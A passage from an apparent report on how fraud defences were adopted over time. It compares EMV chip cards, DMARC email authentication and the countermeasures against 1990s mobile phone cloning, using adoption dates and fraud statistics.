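Shops objected that they would pay for most of the new equipment while the banks, which bore most of the fraud losses, would get most of the savings. The card networks responded with a liability shift, a rule that moves the cost of a fraud to the party that has not adopted the defence. From 2005 (King gives July), a shop without a chip terminal paid for any fraud on a chip card that a chip terminal would have prevented. By the end of August 2006, customers were confirming 99.8% of chip payments with a PIN. That figure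 excludes swiped payments, but King considers the migration nearly complete by then.

Losses on lost and stolen British cards fell every year after 2004 and were 61% lower by 2010. But counterfeit losses rose from £97 million in 2005 to £170 million in 2008, because criminals copied the magnetic stripes of British cards and used the copies in countries that still swiped. As continental Europe switched to chip cards, counterfeit losses fell to £47.6 million in 2010 and £24.2 million in 2017.

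By then, the United States was the obvious place to use a copied card. Its share of fraud committed abroad on British cards rose from 14% in 2005 to 23% in 2010.

### Why the United States waited

Almost every American card terminal had a live connection to the issuer, which could refuse a card reported stolen or a payment that looked unusual for the cardholder. These checks kept fraud low without chips. In *Can Smart Cards Reduce Payments Fraud and Identity Theft?*, Sullivan (2009) called the cost of payment fraud manageable for the time being, but warned that a country without chip cards would attract criminals.

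The change was also expensive. Figliola (2016), in *The EMV Chip Card Transition*, a report for Congress, collects the estimates:

| Item | Magnetic stripe | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| One card | $0.25 to $0.50 | $1 to $4 |
| One terminal | $50 to $100 | $100 to $600 |
| Whole transition | | $6 billion to $8 billion, about 75% of it paid by merchants |

A rough calculation suggests why nobody moved first. Sullivan puts American losses on card purchases at about $3.4 billion in 2009. If counterfeit cards caused 41% of that, as they did for signature debit a year later, chips that stopped all counterfeiting would have saved about $1.4 billion a year and paid for themselves in four to six years. That was a reasonable investment for the industry as a whole, but merchants would have spent $4.5 billion to $6 billion while most of the savings went to the banks, since issuers bore most of the loss when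 a counterfeit card was used in a shop. The banks would have spent only $1.5 billion to $2 billion, but their chips would have been useless until merchants had made their own investment.

Fraud wasn't a large expense for the issuers either. Finextra's *Business case for US migration to EMV called into question* reports that the card company Discover lost $93 million to fraud in 2012, compared with over $1.2 billion to customers who didn't repay their debts. Even the threat of liability didn't persuade some merchants to adopt EMV. Finextra reported that an executive of the hamburger chain Wendy's told a conference that paying for the fraud would be "a whole lot cheaper than putting in (new EMV) terminals".

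The Netherlands had also put off switching to chips, because it approved debit payments online, required a PIN, and had little fraud. When its neighbours adopted chips, Dutch skimming losses rose from €2.5 million in 2005 to over €35 million in 2009, and the banks and retailers had to switch in a hurry. King warned in 2012 that the same could happen in the United States, where it had already started. The fraud rate on American bank-issued credit cards rose from 0.05% in 2004 to 0.09% in 2010, when it first exceeded the British rate.

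### The liability shift of October 2015

Visa announced a liability shift in August 2011 and Mastercard followed in January 2012. Visa also offered a reward. A merchant that took at least 75% of its transactions through chip-enabled terminals could skip an annual security audit, which saved the largest merchants about $225,000 a year. From 1 October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card used in a shop fell as follows:

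| Customer's card | Shop's terminal | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Stripe only | Merchant |
| Stripe only | Chip | Issuer |
| Chip | Chip | Issuer |
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Issuer |

Disputes delayed preparation during the four years of notice. The debit networks and the two big card companies used different software and did not agree to share it until July 2013. Meanwhile, merchants were suing the Federal Reserve over its cap on debit card fees, and some banks were reluctant to reissue debit cards until the courts resolved the case in January 2015. Figliola estimates that issuers lost more than three years of planning for debit cards to the lawsuit and the other disputes. Just before the deadline, only about 392,000 merchant locations, roughly one in twelve, accepted chip cards.

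After that the rollout went quickly. SecurityWeek's *Chip Cards Lead to 70% Drop in Counterfeit Fraud* reports Visa's count of 2.7 million locations accepting chip cards in December 2017 (59% of the total), and American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* reports 3.7 million (about 80%) in June 2019. A better measure is the share of in-person payments in which a chip card met a working chip terminal. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, shows that this share rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022 for credit cards and ordinary debit cards. It probably passed half in 2017 or 2018, because large shops converted early and most spending was already on chip cards. For prepaid cards the share reached only 60%.

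Fuel pumps were the slowest to convert, since replacing the card reader often means rebuilding the pump. The networks set their deadline for pumps at October 2017, then moved it to October 2020 (Hayashi). During the pandemic they moved it again, to 16 April 2021 for Mastercard (2020) and 17 April 2021 for Visa (2020). Two weeks before the new deadline, trade groups asked for six more months and warned that thousands of fuel retailers would miss it, according to Convenience Store News' *Industry Groups Request Delay for Outdoor EMV Liability Shift* (2021). Criminals took advantage of the delay, and by the end of 2019 pumps accounted for 17% of the in-person card fraud losses that American issuers reported to Mastercard.

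### Did counterfeit fraud fall?

The card networks report that counterfeit fraud fell sharply. Visa reported a 70% drop between December 2015 and September 2017. Visa's *Card-present counterfeit fraud down by 82% thanks to chip* gave the 82% figure for chip-enabled merchants three years after the liability shift, and by March 2019 the drop at those merchants was 87%. Mastercard reported an 88% drop between the end of 2015 and the end of 2019, measured as a rate rather than in dollars.

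Hayashi's results for debit cards look very different. She measures fraud in basis points, where one basis point is $1 of fraud per $10,000 spent. She separates dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, from single-message networks, such as STAR and Pulse. Dual-message networks send one message to approve a payment and another to settle it, and grew out of credit cards, which customers signed for. Single-message networks use one message for both, and grew out of cash machines, which need a PIN.

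The table's 2023 figures apply her method to data from the Federal Reserve Board's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs, and Covered Issuer and Merchant*, published in December 2025. The Board divides counterfeit losses by all debit spending, including online purchases, which gives 3.05 basis points for dual-message networks. Dividing by in-person spending alone, where counterfeit cards are used, gives about 8.0.

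| Counterfeit fraud, in basis points of in-person debit spending | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-message networks | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | about 8.0 |
| Single-message networks | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | about 2.2 |

Counterfeit fraud on the dual-message networks was about as common six years after the liability shift as when it took effect. The counterfeit fraud rate in Australia and France was around 0.1 basis points in 2021.

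Part of the gap comes from which merchants the networks count. The 87% drop covers only shops that had installed chip terminals, and criminals with copied cards had reason to use them elsewhere. Visa reported a 62% drop across all merchants over the same period. If the upgraded shops accounted for 80% of losses in 2015, an assumption based on their share of storefronts, losses at the other shops must have risen by 38% for the two percentages to be consistent.

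The two figures also cover different cards. Visa's total includes credit cards, while Hayashi studied only debit cards from large banks, which carry more than two-thirds of debit spending. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for American credit cards since 2016, so fraud on them may have fallen more. The difference between dollars and rates doesn't explain the gap, because when spending grows, a fall in dollars lost means an even larger fall in the rate.

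Hayashi suggests that a revival of skimming explains some of the rise after 2017. A criminal writes stolen data onto a card and damages its chip. When the terminal can't read the chip, it lets the criminal swipe the card instead, a procedure known as fallback. A swiped payment doesn't use the code that protects chip payments. Hayashi cites data from the analytics firm FICO in which the number of skimmed cards rose sharply in 2022 and 2023. She thinks the increase may have started earlier, though she has no direct evidence of that.

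Issuers generally bear the loss on fallback payments, so they have a reason to refuse them. But if they did, honest customers with worn chips could not pay. Issuers have mostly let these payments through, as phone companies have with unsigned calls.

The lack of a PIN on dual-message networks is the most likely reason the two kinds of network diverged. A criminal with a copied stripe can make a payment that needs only a signature, and the big card networks dropped the signature requirement in 2018. On a network that asks for a PIN, the criminal has to steal that too. Fraud on lost and stolen cards fits this explanation. Between 2015 and 2021, it rose from 1.6 to 4.5 basis points on dual-message networks, but only from 1.1 to 1.6 on single-message networks. Some single-message networks now waive the PIN for small payments, however.

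Chips do stop copied cards at terminals that require the chip, and the networks' figures are good evidence of that but poor evidence that cardholders as a group became safer. The liability shift also reduced the pressure on issuing banks to require PINs, because they no longer bore the largest share of losses. On dual-message networks, issuers' in-person losses fell between 2015 and 2021 while total in-person fraud rose, because merchants and cardholders were paying for more of it. By 2021 merchants lost 7.9 basis points, issuers 4.3 and cardholders 2.5.

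### The move to online fraud

A chip protects a payment only when the card is physically present. Online, customers pay by typing in the card's numbers, and a thief who has those numbers can do the same. In every country with data, card-not-present fraud grew as chip cards spread.

In Britain, remote card fraud, which covers internet, mail and telephone orders, rose from £183 million in 2005 to £328 million in 2008. By 2017 it was £409 million, or 72% of all card fraud. In France in 2011, remote payments made up 8.4% of card spending but 61% of card fraud. In Australia, remote fraud jumped in 2014, immediately after the country's liability shifts, and was 85% of card fraud by 2017.

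In the United States, too, in-person card fraud fell, from 12.2 basis points in 2015 to 9.3 in 2016, while remote fraud rose from 15.5 to 18.7. Total card fraud rose from $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion. Total debit card fraud losses rose from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023, and remote fraud accounted for 54.3% of them.

Some of this fraud would have happened without chips because online shopping was growing, but that growth alone cannot explain why the American rate of remote fraud per dollar spent rose in the year when copied cards became harder to use. Criminals also moved to cards and machines that did not yet use chips. Canada put chips on credit cards before debit cards, and debit fraud rose from C$104 million in 2008 to C$142 million in 2009. In Australia, chip readers reached cash machines later than shops, and criminals used copied cards at the machines until about 2016.

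Displacement was only partial, however. British card fraud fell from 0.14% of spending in 2004 to 0.07% in 2017, even though online crime had more than doubled since 2005.

The main defence against remote fraud, 3-D Secure, sends the customer to a page run by the card's issuer, which asks for a password or, in later versions, a one-time code. The share of British online merchants that accepted it rose from 25% in 2007 to at least 59% in 2011, according to surveys cited by Sullivan, and total British card fraud fell from £610 million in 2008 to £341 million in 2011. In France, 3-D Secure covered 41% of remote payments in 2017, and remote fraud had dropped sharply over the previous two years. European Union rules later made a second proof of identity compulsory for many online payments. In the United States, only about 3% of merchants used any such method in 2013. These defences in turn push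 criminals towards tricking customers into making the payment themselves, which a later section covers.

### The five dates

The rollouts took similar amounts of time once they had begun, though the five dates below don't make this obvious. France went from its first chip card to chips on every card in six to eight years. Britain took about four years from its decision, and the United States took six or seven from Visa's announcement to half coverage. The main difference is that the American announcement came 17 years after the EMV standard was created.

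A working chip was available before the starting year in all three countries, so the lag to a workable defence is negative. Counting the American lags from 2008, when US banks first reported on skimming, would shorten each by six years.

| Date | France | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | By 1987 | By about 2002 | By about 2002 |
| Workable defence | 1986: first chip cards (1 year before) | 1994: EMV standard (8 years before) | 1994: EMV standard (8 years before) |
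| Forcing date | No dated rule; the banks converted by 1992 to 1994 | 2005: liability shift (3 years) | October 2015: liability shift (13 years); April 2021 for fuel pumps (19 years) |
| Half coverage | Between 1986 and 1992 (5 years at most) | Between 2004 and August 2006 (2 to 4 years) | 2017 or 2018 (15 to 16 years) |
| Measured effect | By 1995: total card fraud rate down by 89% (8 years at most) | 2005: counterfeit losses fall, then rise abroad until 2008 (3 years) | 2016: in-person fraud rate falls (14 years); no lasting fall in counterfeit fraud on dual-message debit networks by 2021 |

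## Forged email senders and DMARC

Forging the sender of an email takes even less equipment than copying a card. Mail servers still exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), a standard from 1982, when the network's few operators had little reason to distrust one another. The sending server gives a return address for undeliverable mail and the recipient's address, then transmits the message. The message contains its own "From" line, which the recipient sees.

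An email has a return address, like the one on an envelope, and a From line, like the letterhead inside. The two can differ for legitimate reasons, such as when a shop hires a firm to send its newsletter and undeliverable copies go back to the firm. The sender's software writes both, and SMTP does not check either.

### From forged spam to payment fraud

In the 1990s, people who forged email senders mostly wanted to hide their identity. Spammers put false return addresses on their advertisements so that complaints and bounced messages went to somebody else. Section 1 dates phishing to 1996 based on password thieves who posed as staff of the internet provider AOL. They worked largely inside AOL's own service, so they didn't need to forge mail from an outside company.

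Criminals tried sending forged email to customers of the digital currency firm e-gold in 2001. In the autumn of 2003 they began sending it in bulk under the names of eBay, PayPal and several large banks. The lags below are measured from that autumn. Measuring from the e-gold attack would add two years to each.

Payment fraud by email became a category of its own about a decade later. In business email compromise, a criminal emails a firm's accounts staff, posing as the chief executive or a supplier, and asks for an urgent transfer or gives new bank details for the next invoice. The victim sends the money directly, whereas a phisher still has to turn a stolen password into money. The FBI has counted these cases since late 2013. In 2024 it received 21,442 complaints with losses of about $2.8 billion, or roughly $129,000 each.

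### What SPF and DKIM check

The first two defences rely on the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory, where a domain's owner can publish short records for anyone to read.

Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The receiving server takes the domain from the return address, looks up its list, and checks whether the connecting server is on it. But a forger can put his own domain in the return address and publish a list that includes his server. The message then passes SPF even if the From line shows a bank's address.

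Many SPF lists also authorise too many addresses to be of much use. Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2025), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, examined 12.8 million domains in 2023 and found that 34.7% authorised more than 100,000 internet addresses, mostly because the owners had included the whole list of a large hosting or mail company. A criminal who can send from one of those addresses passes the SPF check for every domain that authorises it.

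DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) uses digital signatures, which section 1 explains. The sending server signs the body of the message and some of its header lines, including the From line, and the receiver fetches the public key from the DNS. The signature includes the signer's domain, but this can be any domain, so a forger can sign with his own. If a message has no signature, the receiver can't tell whether it is forged or the owner of the domain in the From line doesn't sign mail.

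DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these checks to the From line, which the recipient sees. A message passes DMARC if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the From line. This match is called alignment. By default, the two domains need only belong to the same organisation, so news.harbourbank.example aligns with mail.harbourbank.example. The domain owner's DMARC record also contains the policy for messages that fail, and it can give an address where receivers send reports of what they saw.

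### One forged message

Suppose that a forger who owns parcelmailer.example sends an invoice that appears to come from accounts@harbourbank.example.

1. The forger gives a return address at parcelmailer.example, writes the bank's address in the From line, and signs the message with parcelmailer's key.
2. SPF passes, because parcelmailer's list includes the forger's server.
3. DKIM passes, because the signature is valid for parcelmailer.
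4. The receiver looks up the DMARC record for harbourbank.example. Neither pass belongs to the bank's domain, so the message fails.

What happens next depends on the bank's policy, provided that the receiver follows it:

| Bank's policy | What happens to the forgery | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|
| No record | The receiver's own spam filter decides | Nothing |
| None | The receiver's own spam filter decides | A report, if the bank gave an address for reports |
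| Quarantine | It goes to the spam folder | The same |
| Reject | The receiver refuses it, and the recipient never sees it | The same |

A bank with a strict DMARC policy can still leave openings for forgers. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Matrix to Metrics* that a domain owner can set a weaker policy for subdomains, which lets a forger invent an address at refunds.harbourbank.example. Until this year, an owner could also apply the policy to only a percentage of failing messages. At 50%, a forger could make up for the blocked messages by sending twice as many.

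### Why owners were afraid to reject

DMARC also fails some legitimate mail. A university may forward messages from a graduate's old address to a personal account. If a bank writes to the old address, the message reaches the personal account from the university's server, which isn't on the bank's SPF list. The bank's DKIM signature normally survives, so the message can still pass DMARC. Mailing lists usually break the signature too, because their software adds a footer or a subject-line tag. The list can pass SPF for its own domain, but that domain doesn't match the author's, so the message fails DMARC.

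In April 2014, domain owners saw that a reject policy could also block legitimate mail. Criminals were using address books taken from Yahoo accounts to send forged mail to the account holders' friends, so Yahoo published a reject policy for yahoo.com. AOL did the same later that month. When a Yahoo user then wrote to a mailing list, other members' mail services refused the copy, and some list software treated the refusals as a sign that those members' addresses no longer worked and unsubscribed them. List operators had to start replacing the author's address in the From line with the list's own.

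Herr and Levine (2026) write in the revised standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, that mailing list operators now treat such workarounds "as a fact of life". They report that engineers have spent a decade trying to let lists work without them, but that none of the methods has become widely used.

The revised standard therefore advises against the strongest setting, reject, for any domain whose users might post to mailing lists. Receivers must not refuse a message solely because the owner's policy is reject, and if they have no other information they must treat the policy as quarantine. Herr and Levine doubt that receivers will comply, since few took precautions for forwarded mail before. Many receivers do refuse such messages, and a cautious owner has to plan for that.

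The owner may also have forgotten which services send mail in its name. A large firm's payroll contractor, survey tool and ticketing system may all send such mail, and a reject policy would block mail from any that the firm has not set up properly. Aggregate reports, which regularly summarize a domain's mail, would reveal these senders, but 20.5% of the domains with a DMARC record in Chenard's *The State of DMARC 2026* (2026) gave no address for receiving them.

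Even domain owners who collect reports are slow to act on forged mail. Herr and Levine advise at least a month of taking no action on mail that fails the check, then a month of quarantine, before moving to reject. Länge and colleagues followed the 100,000 most popular domains from April to December 2025. At the start, 19,625 collected reports but left at least part of the domain unprotected. Eight months later, 2,225 of these, or 11%, had moved to quarantine or reject for all their mail. If the same share of the remaining domains moved every eight months, it would take nearly four years for half of the original group to do so.

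Telling domain owners about their mistakes does little to speed up fixes. Czybik and colleagues emailed 111,951 operators about faulty SPF records, and two weeks later about 3% of the errors were gone. An owner who tightens its DMARC policy risks having its own invoices blocked, while the people it protects are mostly strangers. A bank whose customers blame it for forged mail has more reason to take that risk than a furniture shop does.

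### From a private arrangement to sender rules

SPF dates from 2003, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as an experimental specification in 2006. Yahoo proposed the forerunner of DKIM in 2004, and the IETF published DKIM in 2007. That year PayPal, a frequent target of phishers, arranged privately for Yahoo to discard mail in PayPal's name that lacked a valid signature, and Gmail later agreed to do the same. The approach worked, but other firms could adopt it only by negotiating with each mail service.

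A group that included PayPal, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo published DMARC in January 2012 so that any domain owner could make the same request to every receiver. The IETF issued it as RFC 7489 in 2015, but only as an informational document. On 20 May 2026 the IETF published it as a proposed standard in RFCs 9989, 9990 and 9991. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), work on the revision began in earnest shortly after 2019. The revision drops the percentage setting and lets owners set a policy for subdomains that do not exist, which closes one of the gaps described above.

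Few domain owners adopted DMARC in its first years. Czybik and colleagues collected earlier scans of the million most popular domains, which found DMARC records on 0.5% of them in 2014, 5.1% in 2018 and 11.9% in 2022. Their own scan in May 2023 found records on 22.6%.

Governments began requiring DMARC in 2016, but only for their own domains. Britain's Government Digital Service announced that June that it would require DMARC on service.gov.uk domains from 1 October. In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to publish a DMARC record within 90 days and set it to reject within a year. By industry counts at the time, roughly three-quarters of the domains covered had reached reject by the deadline. Federal agencies had the same forgotten senders as companies, so they probably did better because the order set a deadline and came from a department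 that could follow it up.

For everyone else, the pressure came from the large mailbox providers. In 2022 Google began to require some form of authentication on all mail to Gmail addresses. In October 2023 it announced further rules together with Yahoo (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). Since February 2024, anyone who sends around 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts has had to use both SPF and DKIM, align at least one of them with the domain in the From line, and publish a DMARC record. Microsoft introduced similar rules in May 2025.

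Google at first responded to violations with temporary errors, which gave senders time to fix their systems, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*. It began to step up enforcement only in November 2025, with penalties that included permanent rejections, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

The rules moved domain owners to publish DMARC records. Berezin found that adoption jumped after they took effect, and by July 2026 about 46% of the top million domains had a record, twice the share in May 2023. But a policy of taking no action against forged mail satisfies the rules, and many owners stopped there. Among owners with a record, the share with an enforcing policy fell by 0.44 percentage points in the month before Berezin's count.

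The rules are also a poor fit for business email compromise. A criminal who writes to ten accounts departments sends far fewer than 5,000 messages, and Google's requirements cover only mail to personal Gmail accounts, not to Google Workspace, the version that firms use. By Berezin's count, Workspace handles incoming mail for 21.8% of the popular domains that accept mail. A firm on Workspace still benefits when the domain in the From line has a strict policy, because Google generally follows it. If the policy is "none", the sender rules give the firm no extra protection.

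### Is DMARC deployed?

Counts of DMARC use vary with the measure and the set of domains, as section 1 showed. Most of the recent counts come from companies that sell DMARC services and gain from showing that the work is unfinished. The Karlsruhe study by Länge and colleagues is the most careful count, because it checks the subdomain and percentage settings as well as the main policy. Chenard, whose figures also appeared on the Internet Society's blog, runs the vendor Palisade. The figures for 1.8 million domains come from EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026), and DMARC Report gives the counts behind them. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers 5.5 million domains, and Red Sift covers 73.3 million.

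| Domains counted | Date | Have a record | Ask for quarantine or reject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune 500 companies | 2026 | 95% | at least 76% | EasyDMARC |
| Top 1,000 | Aug 2026 | 72.3% | 60% | Chenard |
| Top 100,000, only those that accept mail | Aug 2026 | 74.1% | 47% | Chenard |
| Top 100,000 | Aug 2026 | 58.1% | 37% | Chenard |
| Top 100,000 | Apr 2025 | 55.6% | 26% | Länge and colleagues |
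| Top 1 million | Jul 2026 | 46% | 22% | Berezin |
| 1.8 million | Early 2026 | 52.1% | 22.9% | DMARC Report |
| 5.5 million | Feb 2026 | 30.4% | 12.8% | DMARCguard |
| 73.3 million | Dec 2025 | 14.9% | 2.5% (reject only) | Red Sift |

The middle rows are more useful for forecasting than the figure a supporter of DMARC might cite, that nearly all of America's largest companies have it, or the one a seller might cite, that 97.5% of domains don't reject forgeries. The 97.5% figure is a poor guide because criminals have little reason to forge obscure domains, and some of the 73.3 million domains never send mail.

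The two counts of the top 100,000 differ by 11 points in the enforcement column, though they are only 16 months apart. Part of the gap comes from the stricter test that Länge and colleagues used. If Chenard's count left out every domain with a percentage below 100 or a weaker subdomain policy, it would fall from 37% to about 33%. The remaining 7 points must be real growth or differences between the two lists. Growth is plausible, since the number of enforcing domains in the EasyDMARC data rose 77%, from 233,249 in 2023 to 411,935 in early 2026. This fits the plateau Berezin describes if the number of do-nothing records grew about as fast.

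The 1.8 million row is harder to reconcile with the row above it. A longer list should contain more obscure domains and so have a lower share with a record, but its share is higher. The two lists evidently differ in more than length, and a difference of a few percentage points in any of these rows means little.

DMARC coverage looks higher when counted by message than by domain. In the message-based figures in section 1, about 89% passed DMARC. Emma's *The Deliverability Download* reports that more than 90% of the volume on its marketing platform carries DKIM signatures. Most legitimate bulk mail is therefore properly authenticated. If receivers refused everything that fails, they would refuse around a tenth of messages, some of them forgeries, while a phone company that refused unsigned calls would lose nearly half. But the pass rate is a poor measure of protection, since a forger can choose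 any well-known domain that lacks a strict policy. The table at the end of this section therefore measures half coverage by the share of domains with a quarantine or reject policy. A better measure would weight each domain by how often criminals want to imitate it, but nobody publishes one.

### Did forged mail and fraud fall?

Google has the best evidence that forged mail became rarer. Kumaran reported that the 2022 requirement cut the number of unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received by 75%. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figure of a further 65% reduction after the 2024 rules, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. These reductions are large, but they include honest newsletters whose senders fixed their settings. The count also misses forgers who authenticate mail from their own domains.

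Scam counts are a more relevant measure, but the cause of a change in them is harder to identify. Wen (2024) wrote in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Wen credited new security features, chiefly AI filters, one of which blocked 20% more spam than before. The sender rules also took effect in 2024, but their share of the improvement is unknown.

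BetaNews' *Less than eight percent of top domains implement the toughest DMARC protection* reports a larger effect from EasyDMARC's data. The share of phishing emails accepted in the United States fell from 68.8% in 2023 to 14.2% in 2025, with little or no improvement in countries such as the Netherlands and Qatar, where guidance is voluntary or absent. But differences in national rules can't explain much of the gap, because the American order of 2017 binds only federal agencies and the mailbox providers' rules apply equally to Dutch and American senders. EasyDMARC also sells a product that these figures make look effective.

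Losses from business email compromise have not clearly fallen. The FBI counted $2.4 billion in 2021, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024, the first year of the Google and Yahoo rules. These figures cover only reported losses, and they might have been higher without DMARC. But a defence that had closed the main route for this fraud should have reduced losses more clearly.

### Lookalike domains and hijacked accounts

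DMARC probably left no clear mark because it stops only forgery of the exact domain. Herr and Levine write that it does not address visually similar domain names or abuse of the display name, the free text that mail programs show beside or instead of the address. A criminal has at least three ways to impersonate Harbour Bank without forging its domain:

- **Lookalike domain.** He registers harbour-bank.example, publishes SPF and DKIM records for it, and adds a reject policy. His messages pass every check, because he really does own the domain in the From line.
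- **Display name.** He opens a free webmail account and sets its name to "Harbour Bank Accounts". Many phone apps show only that name unless the reader taps on it.
- **Hijacked account.** He steals a real employee's password and writes from the real account, sometimes replying within an existing conversation about an invoice. The bank's own server sends and signs the message.

These routes suit business email compromise better than forgery does. A criminal posing as a supplier to change its bank details often needs to read the victim's reply. A reply to a forged address normally goes to the real supplier unless the criminal adds a separate reply address, which an alert clerk may notice. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, has for years traced most of these payment requests to free webmail accounts.

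The evidence that DMARC pushed phishers to lookalike domains is weak. Phishers were already registering domains that resembled eBay's and PayPal's in 2003, nine years before DMARC existed. Some criminals surely switched to lookalikes when a bank's domain became hard to forge, much as robocallers switched to renting real numbers. Others never needed to forge a domain, so even a perfect rollout would not have affected them.

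Lookalike domains need a different defence, such as registering the obvious variants first, asking registrars to take down the rest, or warning users when a sender is new to them. DMARC makes these defences somewhat easier, because a receiver that can trust that the From domain isn't forged can judge the domain by its record, and treat a request for money from a week-old domain as suspicious.

### The five dates

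The table counts from autumn 2003. SPF already existed then, but it does not protect the sender that the recipient sees, so the workable defence dates from DMARC's publication in 2012. The enforcement row is censored for the top 100,000 domains and every larger set. More than half of the top 1,000 domains were enforcing DMARC by August 2026, but the year they passed half is unknown.

| Date | Event | Years since emergence |
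|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Autumn 2003: forged mail from banks, eBay and PayPal goes out in bulk | 0 |
| Workable defence | January 2012: publication of DMARC | 8 |
| Forcing date | October 2017: order to US federal agencies, which requires reject | 14 |
| | February 2024: Google and Yahoo sender rules, which accept a do-nothing policy | 20 |
| Half coverage, any record | By April 2025, among the top 100,000 domains | 21 at most |
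| Half coverage, quarantine or reject | Not reached by August 2026 among the top 100,000 domains (37%) | More than 22 (censored) |
| Measured effect | 2022 to 2023: unauthenticated mail to Gmail users falls by 75%; no fall in losses from business email compromise by 2024 | 18 to 20 for unauthenticated mail; none for losses |

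## Cloned mobile phones in the 1990s

American mobile phone companies in the 1990s paid for the losses from cloned phones themselves, whereas a domain owner who does nothing about forged email mostly exposes other people. Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff (2001), in *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US*, credit the industry's technical countermeasures with virtually eliminating the fraud by the end of the decade. This looks like the fastest repair of the six cases because losses fell quickly once they began to fall, but criminals had by then been cloning phones for six or seven years.

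### How cloning worked

Cellular service began in the United States in 1983 on analogue networks. These networks identified each phone by the customer's ten-digit phone number and a serial number that the manufacturer wrote into the handset's chip. The phone sent both numbers over the air when it was switched on, and then at regular intervals so that the network could find it. The network billed each call to the customer whose numbers the phone sent with it. Phones masked the numbers with a simple coding scheme but did not encrypt them.

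The first large fraud didn't need a real customer's numbers. When a phone roamed, meaning that it called from another company's territory, the local carrier connected the first call while a clearing house in San Angelo, Texas, looked up the phone's pair of numbers. In a trick called tumbling, fraudsters altered phones to present a new serial number with each call, so carriers treated every call as a first call. The industry almost eliminated tumbling by checking the pair before connecting any call, according to RCR Wireless' *Types of Fraud*, but fraudsters then had a reason to steal pairs that belonged to paying customers.

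The numbers needed to clone a phone were easy to steal. *Cellular Telephone Fraud* (1997), the House Judiciary Committee's record of a hearing that September, describes a demonstration by a Secret Service agent. Her modified scanner had picked up the numbers of 86 phones in an hour. She connected a spare handset to a "copycat box", which cost about $1,000 on the street, and entered the serial number of a colleague's phone. This took no more than 30 seconds, although FCC rules required manufacturers to make serial numbers unalterable. The chairman then made a call on the clone.

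Gangs cloned phones in bulk. In Florida, agents arrested a man who sold calls to the Middle East on numbers that accomplices scanned in New York and sent him daily by express mail. The agents seized about 26,000 numbers. A clone generally worked for about one billing cycle, until the real customer opened the bill, according to *Cellular Telephone Cloning*, a report for the US Sentencing Commission (Biderman, Blanchard and colleagues, 2000).

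### The stopgaps

Carriers responded early on by making customers key in a PIN with each call. But the PIN also travelled over the air, and scanners soon captured it. Some of the numbers from the Florida case had PINs beside them. Thomas Wheeler, president of the carriers' trade association, CTIA, told the House Judiciary Committee that PINs had been only a temporary fix.

Cloners liked to use numbers from distant cities, because the customer's own carrier took longer to notice the calls. Carriers restricted roaming to and from some countries. Within the United States, they diverted a customer's first roaming call to an operator or a recording that asked for a postcode or a mother's maiden name. A cloner who had only the two numbers could not answer, but every honest traveller had to answer the questions too.

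Carriers also borrowed profiling software from the credit card industry. It compared each call with the customer's usual pattern and looked for calls that one phone could not have made, such as one from New York at 1:00 and another from Miami at 1:20. It usually caught a clone within one or two days. That cut the loss on each stolen number by more than 90% compared with waiting a month for the bill, but a gang with 26,000 numbers could switch to another.

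Radio fingerprinting, which carriers adapted from a military technique, was much harder to evade. Small physical differences, such as a bend in the antenna, give each phone's signal a slightly different shape. Equipment at the cell site compared the signal with a stored record of the customer's phone, so it could detect a clone even though the clone sent the right numbers. One vendor's system cut off a cloned phone's call in less than seven seconds, according to RCR Wireless' *Both Bandits and Crimefighters Are Sophisticated in Fraud Fight*. CTIA said that fingerprinting had reduced cloning fraud by up to 80% in some large cities.

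It was still a stopgap, because phones kept broadcasting their numbers to anyone with a scanner, and clones worked wherever the carrier had not bought the equipment. In Gregson (1999), *Is Wireless Fraud on the Decline?*, CTIA's head of fraud prevention asks why a small carrier would spend $10,000 on equipment to fix a $2,000 problem.

### The secret key

Authentication removed the underlying weakness. CTIA set out the requirements for it in 1992, an industry committee published the standard in 1994, and suitable phones went on sale about a year later. It works much like the one-time code on a chip card, with a secret key that only the phone and its carrier hold. The network sends a new challenge, and the phone answers with a code calculated from a temporary key that both sides derive from the secret one. The secret key has 2<sup>64</sup> possible values, about 18 billion billion, which was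 too many for the computers of the time to guess.

Authentication protects a call only if both the phone and the network support it. In September 1997 about 30% of American phones did, and some 35 million did not. The cost of new network equipment and the time needed to install it also slowed carriers down, according to RCR Wireless' *Carriers Combating 'Clone 'n Roam' Fraud in Markets*. By November 1998 roughly two-thirds of the 50 largest metropolitan areas had some form of authentication, according to Gregson's *Fraud Shows First Decline* (1998). If half of all phones supported it by then and were spread evenly, authentication would have covered only about a third of the phones in the largest cities.

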